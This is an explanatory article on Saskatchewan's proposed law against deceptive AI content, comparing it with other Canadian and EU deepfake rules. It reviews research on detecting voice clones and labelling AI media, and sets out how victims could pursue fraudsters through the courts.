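A general claim over deceptive AI content would be most useful for fakes that existing laws don't cover well. Suppose the hardware-store owner's customers see a fake video in which she endorses a political party she has never supported. A defamation claim would probably fail, because backing a lawful party doesn't normally damage a person's reputation. The Privacy Act's rule on gain is a poor fit because the maker wants votes, not money. The video also isn't sexual and doesn't cheat anyone of property, so she would struggle to find a claim today. The bill might give her one if it protects the person depicted as well as the person deceived.

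None of these statutes has an equivalent to the duty to mark realistic AI content. If breaking that duty is a provincial offence, the police could charge the maker of the teacher's video without proving that he meant to harm her, which would help a victim who can't afford to sue. The man who called the grandmother would also be breaking the rule if it covers live calls, but police who could identify him could already charge him with fraud.

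## Is it the first law of its kind in Canada?

Saskatchewan's bill would not be Canada's first law against deepfakes. On 17 November 2026, when the bill was only at first reading, McLeod told reporters that the province was the first Canadian jurisdiction to provide a legislative framework on deceptive AI. By then, Manitoba's law on election deepfakes was a year old, Alberta's was seven months old, and Parliament had passed one in June.

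The statement is easier to defend with the emphasis on "framework". The earlier laws each deal with one kind of fake, while the Saskatchewan bill reportedly covers deceptive AI content in general. McLeod probably meant something like this. Kervin attributes the description to the province as well as to McLeod, so it was probably a prepared line. No other Canadian government appears to have introduced a bill that broad, although a federal MP introduced one six months before McLeod did.

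### Election deepfakes

Manitoba's justice minister, Matt Wiebe, introduced a bill on election disinformation in March 2025. The province already punished false information about candidates, but its chief electoral officer, Shipra Verma, had asked for broader rules. Global News' *Manitoba bill takes aim at deepfakes, election disinformation, voter misdirection* reports that the bill banned altered images and recordings intended to affect an election result, as well as deliberate falsehoods about who may vote and how officials behave. The bill received royal assent on 6 November 2025, according to the Government of Manitoba's *The Election Financing Amendment and Elections Amendment Act* (2025).

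Manitoba's commissioner of elections can send the person behind the material a "stop notice", which usually gives them 24 hours to comply. Anyone who ignores it faces a penalty of up to $20,000 a day. Wiebe wanted to distinguish people who are wrong from people who lie, so many of the provisions apply only to someone who knows that a statement is false or is reckless about whether it is.

Alberta put its rules in Bill 23, the *Justice Statutes Amendment Act, 2026* (Legislative Assembly of Alberta, 2026), which amended the province's election finance law and took effect on 16 April 2026. The rules cover only depictions of people on a fixed list, which includes party leaders, ministers, members of the legislature, candidates and election officials. To be covered, a depiction must be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it, and it must depend substantially on technology rather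 than on another person's talent for impersonation. The definition does not mention AI, so it would also cover genuine clips that someone had spliced together misleadingly with ordinary editing software.

Alberta's law is stricter with people who make deepfakes than with people who share them. It prohibits creating a deepfake that would be likely to mislead electors if published, even if the maker never publishes it and doesn't mean to mislead anyone. Sharing a deepfake is illegal only if the sharer intends to mislead. The Government of Alberta's *Improving democratic processes and protections*, an overview of the changes, draws the same distinction. Neither rule applies if the person depicted consented.

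Suppose the hardware-store owner were running for Alberta's legislature, and a rival's supporter made an AI video in which she promises to close the local hospital. The supporter would be breaking the law if the video was likely to mislead voters, even if he meant it as a joke. A worried neighbour who reposted the video would not be breaking the law if he believed it was real.

Alberta's Election Commissioner could then order the supporter in writing to stop and to destroy the video. The commissioner needs only "reason to believe" that the supporter broke the rule, and does not have to go to court first. The supporter could have to pay up to $10,000 for the deepfake and up to $10,000 more for each day he ignored the order. For an organisation, both limits are $100,000, so a campaign group that ignored the order for five days could owe up to $500,000 on top of the first penalty. The province's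 chief electoral officer can also have the deepfake removed, and is not liable for trespass if that means taking down a poster.

Biometric Update reported that the ban applies at all times, not just during campaigns. The content also doesn't have to be political. A fake video of Smith selling cryptocurrency, like the ones of Moe, would probably break the law because it would mislead voters about what she had said.

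The federal ban came next, when the Strong and Free Elections Act (Bill C-25) received royal assent on 18 June (Government of Canada, 2026). Federal law already forbade people to pass themselves or someone else off as a candidate, but as Nichols explains, that rule did not cover a person who manipulated a party leader's voice or image without claiming to be the leader. The new rule is harder to enforce against makers of deceptive content than Alberta's is, because it requires an intent to mislead. The Commissioner of Canada Elections, who investigates breaches of federal election law, enforces the new federal rule.

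None of these three laws would help a candidate for Saskatchewan's own legislature. If McLeod's bill turns out to contain election rules, they would fill that gap, but Saskatchewan's neighbours already have such rules.

### Intimate images

After McLeod's statement, Simes added that Alberta had passed legislation on fake content of politicians and on the use of AI to spread intimate images. The measure on intimate images had not yet passed. Alberta's government had introduced it on 27 October in Bill 33, and the bill's provisions were all still proposals on 19 November, according to Calgary Dispatch's *Alberta Bill 33 draws criticism over public-sector hiring rules* (2026). The legislature passed the measure within the next two weeks. The Government of Alberta's *Fall sitting concludes and delivers for Albertans* (2026), published on 3 December, lists it among the legislation passed but does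 not say when it takes effect.

In 2017, Alberta passed an Act that lets victims sue over intimate images shared without consent. Marck notes that it was among the first provinces to do so. The spread of fake nudes in schools has since shown that the law is dated. Police charged a Calgary teenager in December 2025 over fakes of students from several schools, and charged two Edmonton boys about six months later.

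Bill 33 would extend the law to AI-generated images, videos and audio, according to the Government of Alberta's news release, *Scrapping DEI hiring practices* (2026). Victims could sue over a threat to share such material even if nobody carried it out. They could also withdraw earlier consent, and sue someone whose negligence let the material get out. A new provincial offence of sharing intimate images without consent would carry a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

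Much of that conduct has been a federal crime since Bill C-16 took effect in July, with a far higher maximum sentence. The provincial rules go furthest beyond federal law on sound recordings. The federal definition requires a visual representation, so it would not cover an audio-only sexual recording made with a clone of a real woman's voice. Alberta's law refers to audio, which suggests that it would cover such a recording.

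Nova Scotia's government introduced its amendments on 10 September 2026, and there is no confirmation that they have passed. Fitzpatrick reported that they would extend the province's Intimate Images and Cyber-protection Act to images created or altered with AI. That Act already lets a victim ask a court for compensation and an order to take images down.

Saskatchewan has a stronger case for being early on altered intimate images than on elections. It extended its Privacy Act to cover these images in 2022, four years before Alberta made a comparable change. British Columbia already has a tribunal that hears claims about them.

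### Federal bills aimed at companies

Two federal bills would regulate the services that carry or generate harmful content, leaving other laws to deal with the people who make it. Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, is a government bill. Karadeglija (2026), in *Ottawa moves to bar kids under 16 from social media, regulate chatbots*, reported its introduction on 10 June. It would create a new regulator and force platforms to block children under 16. Karadeglija (2026), in *Here’s what you need to know about Ottawa’s new policies*, reported that the government introduced a privacy bill and an AI strategy in the same two weeks.

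C-34 would also require chatbot makers to act "responsibly", reduce the risk that a chatbot gives users harmful content, and have procedures for users in crisis, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, said the bill's effectiveness would depend on how the details were worked out. The part relevant to deepfakes is the requirement on labelling AI-generated content. The bill's last confirmed stage is its introduction.

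Michael Coteau, a Liberal member of Parliament, introduced Bill C-277 on 6 May 2026. It deals only with deepfakes and is almost as broad as the Saskatchewan bill. In the House of Commons of Canada's *Regulating the Online Use of Deepfakes Act* (2026), "deepfake" covers any photograph, video or audio recording that uses an identifiable person's features and was made or edited with AI to seem authentic. The term is not limited to politicians or sexual content.

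The bill would give platforms four main duties:

- set up a process for finding deepfakes, including a way for users to report them
- take reasonable steps to make sure that every deepfake on the service is clearly identified as one
- take reasonable steps to keep out deepfakes that may cause someone significant harm
- remove those harmful deepfakes as soon as feasible after identifying them

Significant harm includes humiliation, damage to reputation and loss of business. The platform that carried the fake investment advertisement would therefore have to remove the video once the platform had identified it, and the store owner would not need to find the promoter or go to court. But neither she nor the customer who lost $20,000 would receive anything under the bill. Its only sanction is a financial penalty, in amounts cabinet would set later, on the company and any directors or officers who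 took part in the breach.

C-277 is the main obstacle to McLeod's claim. Even on the generous reading, in which a bill counts as providing a framework, Coteau's bill came first. McLeod could answer that a private member's bill lacks government backing and seldom becomes law. In June, C-277's status page, the Parliament of Canada's *Regulating the Online Use of Deepfakes Act* (2026), listed the bill as "outside the order of precedence", meaning it had not reached the queue for debate. Even so, McLeod can safely say only that his is the first government bill in Canada on deceptive AI content in general.

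### The measures compared

| Measure | Subject | Target | Remedy or penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatchewan's bill, as reported | Deceptive AI audio and images in general, and AI intimate images | Makers | Compensation; court orders to destroy and remove content; a duty to mark it; police enforcement, with no penalty reported | Introduced 17 November 2026 |
| Manitoba's election law | Election disinformation, including deepfakes | People who release it | Stop notice from the commissioner of elections; up to $20,000 a day for ignoring it | Royal assent 6 November 2025 |
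| Alberta's Bill 23 | Deepfakes of politicians and election officials | Makers, and sharers who intend to mislead | Election Commissioner's order to stop and destroy; up to $10,000 for a person or $100,000 for an organisation, and the same again for each day of defiance | In force since 16 April 2026 |
| Bill C-25 (federal) | Deepfakes of federal political figures | Makers and sharers who intend to mislead | Enforcement by the Commissioner of Canada Elections under federal election law | Royal assent 18 June 2026 |
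| Alberta's Bill 33 | Intimate images, video and audio, including AI-made material | People who share or threaten to share, including some who do so through negligence | Civil claim; fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both | Passed by 3 December 2026; start date unconfirmed |
| Nova Scotia's amendments | Intimate images, including AI-made ones | Sharers | Civil claim, in which the victim need not prove lack of consent | Introduced 10 September 2026; passage unconfirmed |
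| Bill C-34 (federal) | Harmful content on social media and from chatbots | Companies | Duties that a new regulator would oversee | Introduced 10 June 2026; no later stage confirmed |
| Bill C-277 (federal) | Deepfakes of any identifiable person | Platforms | Duties to find, label and remove; financial penalties at levels set by regulation | First reading 6 May 2026; not in the queue for debate in June |

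### One harm at a time, or deception in general

Canadian legislatures have mostly dealt with deepfakes one harm at a time, by amending existing laws. Global News' *Manitoba throne speech to include ban on AI images in real estate* (2026) reports that Manitoba's government is planning an even narrower measure, which could stop an estate agent from using AI to furnish an empty living room in a picture. Saskatchewan's bill might only require the same picture to be marked as AI-generated.

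One advantage of this approach is that officials already enforce election law and can order someone to stop within days. The drafters also don't have to define deception for every setting. The disadvantage is that the laws don't cover new scams. The video of the store owner recommending an investment fund would break none of the deepfake laws passed so far, because she isn't a politician and the video isn't sexual.

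A general law would cover that video and would not need an amendment each time scammers found a new use for the technology. But it would need a single definition of deception that fits a scam call, a campaign video and a joke. It also has no obvious enforcer. McLeod named the police, who have many other duties, and a victim who sues would have to wait for a court, whereas a candidate in Alberta could go to the Election Commissioner.

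A general ban is also more open to constitutional challenge than an election rule. If the province enforced the ban through fines, it would resemble the federal crime of fraud, and a defendant could argue that Saskatchewan was making criminal law. The argument might well fail, because courts allow federal and provincial offences to overlap when each serves a valid purpose. In 1960, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld Manitoba's offence of careless driving, although the Criminal Code already covered criminally negligent driving. The right to sue is less open to this challenge than fines would be.

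The duty to mark AI content may be the most novel part of the Saskatchewan bill. No other measure in the table is known to put this duty on the people who make the content. C-277 would put it on platforms, and C-34 would regulate services, not their individual users.

### Makers or platforms

The provincial laws mainly target people who make or share fakes, while C-34 and C-277 target companies. The split isn't exactly between federal and provincial law, since C-25 is federal and applies to individuals. Alberta's higher penalties for organisations could apply to a company, but usually only one that made a deepfake or spread it to mislead. A platform that merely hosted the video would rarely have that intent.

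A 2025 study by Qiwei Li and colleagues, which Marck discusses, supports regulating platforms directly. It found that platforms often fail to respond when victims report intimate images, and often act only after other people have reshared them.

Provinces can compel platforms to act in individual cases, and Saskatchewan already lets judges order companies to remove defamatory posts and intimate images. It would be harder for a province to make a global service build a system for detecting deepfakes, because Parliament has power over broadcasting and over communications that cross provincial borders, and a company could argue that such a rule falls under that power. Coteau's bill seems to be worded with this argument in mind. It defines a social media service as one whose main purpose is to facilitate "interprovincial or international online communication", which is under federal jurisdiction.

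## Would a labelling rule keep people from being deceived?

A duty to mark AI content protects people only if the maker marks the content, the mark stays on while others share it, the viewer notices it, and the viewer then believes the content less. The chances multiply, so if each of these four steps happened 80 per cent of the time, to take an invented figure, the rule would work in about 41 per cent of cases. The real rates depend heavily on the maker, since a careful company will mark nearly all its AI advertisements and a fraudster will mark almost none.

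### How well people recognise fakes without a mark

People need a label on AI-generated voices because they mostly can't hear the difference. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service, ElevenLabs, to clone 220 people's voices from two recordings of each person. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same person, listeners said yes about 80 per cent of the time. The typical listener said yes to only 11 per cent of pairs from two different people with similar voices, so listeners weren't simply agreeing to everything.

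Of these experiments, this one is the most like the grandmother's phone call. Nobody had told the listeners that some voices might be AI-generated, and she too would be wondering whether the caller was her grandson, not whether the voice was a machine's. She might do better than the listeners because she knows her grandson's voice and they didn't know the speakers, but she would also be frightened and listening over the phone, which could make it harder.

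Barrington and colleagues played single clips to another 300 listeners and asked whether each voice was real or AI-generated. Listeners correctly identified 61 per cent of the clones and 67 per cent of the real voices, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They did better with longer clips. Their age made no measurable difference, which is relevant to the bill because the minister presented it alongside a seniors' group.

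Other experiments give similar or worse results. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, by Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), 50 listeners took clones for human 58 per cent of the time and real voices for human 62 per cent of the time, a gap small enough to be chance. Another 50 listeners took generic AI voices, which copy nobody in particular, for human only 41 per cent of the time. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) tested 22 listeners using scripts from typical scam calls. The listeners were right only 37.5 per cent of the time, but that figure deserves little weight because the sample was so small.

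In the largest study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), 1,768 people played an online game in which they judged whether voice clips were real or fake. They recognised 71 per cent of the fakes, which came from 138 speech systems, but only 61 per cent of those from commercial services. The game presented hard fakes more often than easy ones, which lowers the score. But the players had volunteered and learned the right answer after every clip, which probably raises it. They recognised only 64 per cent of the genuine recordings, down from 73 per cent in a 2021 version of the game, and were no better than the earlier players at recognising fakes.

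Results for video vary more. In *DF26* (2026), an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly from technical universities, recognised 76 per cent of real videos but only 53 per cent of the fakes in a new collection. They recognised 70 to 75 per cent of the fakes in two comparable collections. The 195 participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) recognised 72 per cent of deepfakes and 79 per cent of real videos, and were equally confident about both.

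How a video was made also affects how often people recognise it as AI. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 viewers spotted 79 per cent of clips that AI had animated from a still image but only 43 per cent of those it had generated from a typed description. The clips showed historical scenes, film material and nature, so the result may not apply to a video of a talking shopkeeper.

All of these studies except the experiment with paired voices had people looking for fakes. The retired customer who sees the hardware-store owner recommend a fund is thinking about his savings, so he would probably do worse at spotting a fake. He therefore needs a mark, if one can reach him.

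### Marking the content and keeping the mark

The simplest kind of label is a visible mark, such as a caption on a video, which anyone can read without special software. It is also the easiest to remove. Cropping cuts off a caption in the corner, and trimming a recording cuts off a spoken notice at the start. A caption across the middle of the picture is harder to remove, but an honest advertiser won't want one there.

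A watermark is a pattern in the pixels or sound that is too faint for people to notice but that software can detect. Because it runs through the whole file, a good one can survive some cropping and the compression that platforms apply to uploads. Filming the screen or re-recording the sound from a loudspeaker weakens the pattern and may destroy it. Someone can also try to remove it by editing the file heavily or running it through another AI program.

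Watermarks also require the company that makes the AI tool to build them in and something at the receiving end to look for them. Bhatti and colleagues note that audio watermarks typically rely on this kind of system-wide deployment. To protect the grandmother, the caller's cloning software would have to add a watermark that survives the phone network, and her phone or phone company would have to check for it during the call.

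Provenance data is a record attached to a file that lists which tool made the file and what edits followed. The best-known standard is Content Credentials, which Adobe, Microsoft and other companies support. The software adds a digital signature, so anyone who checks the file can tell whether someone has changed the picture or the record. But a screenshot or re-recording is a new file without the record, and many platforms remove the record from uploads, so its absence doesn't show whether content is genuine. The technique is better for confirming that real content is real. The store owner could sign her real advertisements, but her customer would have to think of checking for the signature.

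A customer can watch the promoter's video without seeing a label even if the promoter complied with the rule. Suppose he captions the video as AI-generated, and his software adds a watermark and a provenance record. A viewer then films the screen, crops the clip to fit a phone and posts it to a family chat. The new clip has no caption or provenance record, and the chat app doesn't check for watermarks.

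Platforms could restore the label by detecting AI content themselves, which is roughly what Coteau's federal bill would require. The 2023 paper *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* explains that, when content has no watermark, software can search for statistical and other inconsistencies that AI tools leave behind. Such software is better than people at detecting fakes. The detector that Müller and Choong used was right 94.5 per cent of the time, but only about 84 per cent of the time on fakes from speech systems built on language models, one of the main current types. They also warn that detectors do poorly on fakes from unfamiliar tools.

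Even a detector that is right 94.5 per cent of the time isn't accurate enough for automatic labelling, because most of what people post is real. If a platform checked 10,000 clips, 100 of them fake, and the detector was equally accurate on real and fake clips, it would catch about 95 fakes but also flag about 545 genuine clips. Roughly six out of seven labels would be wrong, and users would soon learn to ignore them.

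### Noticing a label and believing it

Experiments on labels usually put the label directly in front of participants, so they reveal little about how often people notice one on a crowded screen. They reveal more about how people respond once they notice a label.

Whether a label prevents deception may depend partly on its wording. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) distinguish labels that explain how content was made from labels that warn it could mislead. Warning labels reduced belief in the misleading content they tested. Saskatchewan's duty, as reported, would require only a mark that the content is AI, so the fund promoter's video would carry the same words as the store owner's honest announcement of a sale.

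A deepfake can still do much of its harm when people believe the label on it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. Each participant watched a deepfake of someone who appeared to confess to a crime or a moral wrong, then answered questions about the person's guilt. Some read a warning beforehand that the video was a deepfake. Many who had read the warning still relied on the video in their answers, including people who said they believed the warning and knew the video was fake.

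This could hurt the teacher in the fake video with the racist remark, because a parent may accept that AI made the clip and still feel uneasy about her. An experiment with American and Dutch participants found a similar effect. According to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, viewers found deepfakes of politicians far less believable than genuine articles, probably because the statements were so bizarre, but the deepfakes still hurt the politicians' reputations. The researchers had shown some participants a media literacy warning beforehand and others a point-by-point correction afterwards.

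A label should help the customer more, because he trusts the fund only because the store owner seems to recommend it. Once he accepts that she never did, he has little reason to send $20,000. If so, labels would work better against fraud than against smears, although fraudsters are the people least likely to use them.

A widely reported experiment found that labels did not change how persuasive AI-generated policy messages were, but it provides little evidence about deepfakes. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans short arguments about policies such as paying college athletes and importing medicines, and varied whether a label attributed the text to AI or to a human expert. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, whichever label they carried, although Hedrih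 (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, notes that most participants believed the labels. Deepfakes are different because an argument for importing medicines is equally sound whoever wrote it, while an endorsement is worthless if the person never gave it.

Labels can also mislead, because readers may take a label about how something was made as a judgment of whether it is true. The Debrief describes an experiment in the *Journal of Science Communication* in which more than 400 people judged social media posts about science. An AI label made false posts seem more credible and accurate ones less so. It is unclear why a label would help a false post, and the finding should be replicated before anyone bases policy on it. The loss of trust in accurate posts is easier to understand, and it would hurt the store owner if customers stopped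 believing her sale was real.

### What people conclude from a missing label

People who get used to labels may start to assume that anything without one is real. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* raises this problem and points out that labelling all AI-generated media isn't feasible. There is good evidence of a similar effect with fact-checks. In 2020, the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried a warning, readers rated the false headlines without one as more accurate. Researchers have only begun to test whether AI labels on pictures and videos have this effect.

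The effect would be welcome if nearly everyone obeyed the rule. People who now doubt a third of genuine recordings, as the players in the listening game did, could trust unmarked ones more. But if honest makers comply and fraudsters don't, a labelling law could make the promoter's unmarked video slightly more convincing. Nobody has measured the size of this effect for deepfakes. It would probably be small in Saskatchewan, because most of what people there see online comes from places where the provincial rule doesn't apply, so they would have little reason to expect labels.

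### The European Union's rule

The most prominent law to compare with Saskatchewan's proposal is the EU's AI Act. Article 50 of the Act has required people to label deepfakes since 2 August 2026, as Global News reported in *Europe’s new AI transparency rules are in effect. Should Canada copy them?* (2026). A July amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed most of the Act's rules on high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment left Article 50 largely untouched, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me*.

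Article 50 requires companies that provide AI tools to mark the output in a way that software can read, such as with a watermark or provenance data. Businesses and others who use the tools to make a deepfake must clearly disclose that it is artificial, no later than when a person first sees or hears it. The disclosure duty doesn't apply to someone acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, so it would cover the store owner and the promoter, but probably not a former pupil who made the fake video of the teacher out of spite. The reports on Saskatchewan's bill refer simply to creators and mention no such exemption.

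Artists and satirists have a lighter duty. They must still disclose a deepfake that is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A comedian could presumably put the notice in the credits or the description instead of across the picture. No report mentions an equivalent in Saskatchewan's labelling rule.

Breaches of the EU's labelling rule can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. FEDIL adds that content published before 2 August needs no label. For fake nudes, the EU uses an outright ban instead of labels. Since 2 December, it has prohibited AI "nudification" applications, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains.

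The duty on toolmakers is the most important difference from what is known of Saskatchewan's bill, because it doesn't depend on the honesty of the person using the tool. Some wrongdoers use ordinary commercial services. In January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Barrington and colleagues recount that a magician named Paul Carpenter made the recording for $150 with ElevenLabs, which sold instant cloning for as little as $5 a month. An automatic watermark could have identified the recording as AI-generated without Carpenter's help. A more careful fraudster would choose software that adds no watermark, or switch the watermark off in a program run on his own computer.

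A province acting alone could hardly impose such a duty on the world's AI companies, but the federal government might. According to The Canadian Press' *Human or AI bot?* (2026), the federal government asked Canadians in July 2026 for their views on the transparency of AI systems, and the AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced the consultation with an AI-generated video of Toronto's CN Tower taking off like a rocket.

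### The fraudster who won't label

The obvious objection to a labelling rule is that the people it is meant to stop will ignore it. Someone already risking prison for fraud is unlikely to worry about having to label AI content.

This prediction about fraudsters is right. The best reply is that the rule can be useful even when they break it. If a missing label is itself a breach, the authorities can act without proving harm or an intent to deceive. They could do so on the day the video appears, before the customer has sent his $20,000. A platform that wanted to help could also remove the video as unlabelled without investigating the fund.

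The rule might also deter people who help fraudsters without being fully committed to the fraud. A freelance editor in Saskatoon who makes a convincing video for a client can tell himself that what the client does with it is not his business, but the legal duty to label it would be his own. Such a duty might have deterred someone like Carpenter, who made the Biden recording for a small fee.

Even under a labelling rule, somebody has to prove that AI made the content, and an anonymous promoter abroad would be no easier to identify for a label offence than for fraud. A rule that needs no proof of harm would also catch the store owner's unmarked sale video, and a court may want the government to justify compelling her speech.

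It isn't known whether Saskatchewan's bill works this way, because neither Simes nor any other reporter explains what happens when someone leaves out the label. If the label matters only once a victim has sued and proved a loss, McLeod can't use the best reply to the objection, and the rule would mainly bind people who didn't intend to deceive anyone.

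## Could courts and police reach the people who make the fakes?

Supporters of the bill mostly cite two frauds, and in both the victim seldom knows who is responsible. One, McKendrick's example, is a caller who pretends to be a grandchild and asks for money. The other is an advertisement in which Moe seems to recommend a cryptocurrency scheme. *Investor Alert* (2025), from the Financial and Consumer Affairs Authority of Saskatchewan, warned in March about fake news articles that showed him endorsing two trading platforms, CanCap and BitCan, neither registered in the province. By August, video advertisements were using his voice as well as his face.

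### How much fraud there is, and how much of it uses AI

Canadians reported losing about $351 million to fraud in the first half of 2026, according to the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Fraud Trends* (2026). That is close to the rate for 2025, when the Centre received more than 112,000 reports and losses passed $704 million. Investment fraud, which would include the Moe advertisements, cost the most in both periods. The Centre's *Top 10 frauds in 2025* (2026) puts that year's investment fraud losses at $351 million among 3,867 victims, or about $91,000 each. Calls to grandparents are not on that list. The type in tenth place had 1,093 reports, so the Centre probably received fewer about these calls.

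The real numbers are much higher. The Centre estimates that victims report only 5 to 10 per cent of frauds, and many feel too ashamed to tell anyone. A 2019 Statistics Canada survey, cited in Wealth Professional's *Canadian fraud, extortion stats revealed in national crime report*, found that 11 per cent of fraud victims had gone to the police.

Nobody appears to have counted how many of these frauds involve AI. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *The rise of fraud* (2026) lists AI among the tools that criminal networks use, but the Centre classifies frauds by the kind of story the victim heard, not by the technology used. A reliable count would be hard to make because someone fooled by a voice clone can't tell whether it was a clone or a good actor.

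The Centre's half-year summary has no figure for Saskatchewan, and local counts are incomplete. The RCMP, the federal force that polices most of the province outside the larger cities, received 3,532 fraud reports in 2024, up from 1,950 in 2014, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Fraud Prevention Month* (2026). The province's financial regulator opened 37 investment fraud files in 2024, with losses of nearly $3.7 million, paNOW reported. The Saskatchewan RCMP (2025) recorded $5.3 million in losses from 57 fraud reports in the north of the province over four months. Although the RCMP figure covers more kinds of fraud, the gap suggests that the regulator hears about only a small part of the problem.

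### Finding out who did it

Evidence for a lawsuit can disappear within hours, so the hardware-store owner should save the video itself, the page address, the account name and the date. A link alone is little use once the post is gone. In April 2025, TR, a British Columbia woman who wanted the platform X to delete an intimate image of her, sent X a list of links. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Re X Corp* (2025) records that the links later stopped working and that she had no screenshots of those posts, so the tribunal couldn't tell what they had shown. She succeeded in that case because she had a screenshot of another post.

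A phone call leaves less evidence. The grandmother may have a number on her display, but callers can fake that. If she sent the $5,000 through a bank, her best evidence is the record of the payment. If she gave cash to a courier at her door, she may have only a description of him.

The next step is to find out who is behind the account or the payment. A Canadian court can order a company to disclose this information even if the company did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this a Norwich order, after a 1973 English case in which a drug company wanted the names of people importing a product that infringed its patent. The applicant has to show that it has a genuine claim, that the company was somehow involved in the events, and that there is no other practical way to get the information. The judge then weighs the need for disclosure against the account holder's privacy.

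The applicant usually pays the company's reasonable costs as well as her own lawyer. The internet provider Rogers wanted to charge a film company $100 an hour to look up one customer suspected of piracy. In 2018 the Supreme Court of Canada held that Rogers could recover reasonable costs for work that copyright law didn't already require it to do for free. The fee was small, but a lawyer needs many hours to prepare and argue an application. The grandmother could easily spend more than $5,000 to learn one name, and she would probably have to apply to the Court of King's Bench, since small claims courts have narrower powers.

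The name may also be the wrong one. Fraudsters often receive money through a "mule", someone who lets them use a bank account for a fee. The platform's records may lead to an advertising account that the promoter hijacked or paid for with a stolen card. Each answer can lead to another company and another court application, while companies delete old connection records. If an American company won't comply with a Canadian order, US courts can compel it to provide evidence for a foreign lawsuit, but the victim then needs an American lawyer too.

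A victim is most likely to find the mule or the courier, because they have to be in Canada or have an account here. But as reported, the bill allows claims against creators, and neither of them made the fake, so the grandmother would have to rely on older law to sue the mule.

### Bringing the case in Saskatchewan

Establishing a court's jurisdiction is usually easier than identifying the person responsible. Under Saskatchewan's Court Jurisdiction and Proceedings Transfer Act, a court can hear a case that has a real and substantial connection to the province, and it presumes that connection if the wrong took place there. Judges generally treat deceit as happening where the victim received the lie and acted on it, and defamation as happening where people saw the material. The grandmother and the store owner could therefore both sue at home, even if the person responsible had never been to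 Canada.

A defendant can still argue that a court elsewhere would be more suitable. In 2018 the Supreme Court of Canada stopped an Ontario libel case against the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* because Israel was clearly the better place to hear it. The argument would be much weaker if the person suing were a Saskatoon shopkeeper whose customers and witnesses live in the city.

Platforms can also point to their terms of service, which often require users to sue in California. Canadian judges don't always enforce such terms. *Forum Selection Clause Overruled in Cross-Border Cyberlibel Case* (Potts, 2026) describes a British Columbia man's defamation claim against X over what he alleged was a coordinated online campaign. The province's Court of Appeal let the claim go ahead in British Columbia despite the California clause.

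The plaintiff must then serve the defendant, which means formally delivering the court papers. Serving someone abroad can take months, and serving a large company can also be slow. TR applied for a penalty against X on 8 April 2025, but X didn't file its response until 16 July. The tribunal attributed the delay to her difficulties in serving the company, which wasn't legally required to accept the papers through its online portal.

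### Winning and collecting

A fraudster abroad will probably ignore the lawsuit. The court can then give judgment without a trial, so winning may be the quickest and cheapest step. A defendant who fights the case makes it far more expensive. *X can't be ordered to delete intimate image from platform* (Steacy, 2026) reports that X spent roughly US$119,000 on lawyers to oppose a single later application by TR, even though the tribunal is meant to be simple enough to use without a lawyer. In Canadian courts the loser normally pays part of the winner's legal costs, but that doesn't help if the loser has vanished.

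A victim who wins a judgment still has to collect the money. If the defendant lives in Saskatchewan, the sheriff can take it from his bank account or wages. Bankruptcy wouldn't free him from a debt for money he got by fraudulent misrepresentation. If he lives abroad, the victim has to ask a court there to recognise the judgment and then find something the defendant owns. The customer's $20,000 could have passed through several accounts and into cryptocurrency on the day he sent it.

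A judge can freeze a suspect's assets before trial, but the applicant has to act within days and usually has to promise to pay for any damage if the order proves unjustified. Applying can make sense for a company that has lost millions. The grandmother would do better to phone her bank at once, as the Anti-Fraud Centre advises, because the bank may be able to stop the transfer if the money hasn't already been moved.

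### Getting copies removed

A victim who can't find the maker of a fake can usually identify the platform that hosts it. Without a court order, platforms mainly follow their own terms of service, and reporting a fraudulent advertisement under those terms is probably the fastest remedy. A platform that knows about a defamatory post and leaves it up may become liable in Canada. The harm-reduction duties in the federal Safe Social Media Act wouldn't cover investment fraud, so the strongest tool is a court order that names the platform company.

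The leading case is *Google v. Equustek*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2017. Equustek, a small technology firm in British Columbia, accused its former distributor, Datalink, of relabelling its products and using its trade secrets to make a competing product. Datalink disobeyed court orders, left the province and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google removed 345 of Datalink's pages from its Canadian search results, but Datalink moved its material to new pages, and buyers in other countries could still find it. A judge then ordered Google to stop listing Datalink's websites anywhere in the world.

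The Supreme Court upheld the order by seven votes to two. The majority accepted that Google had done nothing wrong but found that its search results kept Datalink in business. Datalink made most of its sales outside Canada, so an order limited to Canada would not have stopped the harm. Google could ask the judge in British Columbia to change the order if it forced Google to break another country's law.

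Google went to a federal court in California instead. Later in 2017 that court blocked enforcement of the order in the United States, because American law protects search engines from liability for other people's content. The order remained valid in Canada.

*Equustek* is encouraging for the store owner because her promoter is as hard to find as Datalink was. A judge could use the same power to order a search engine to de-index his pages. But he can keep opening new ones, and his victims are more likely to see the video in a social media feed than through a search.

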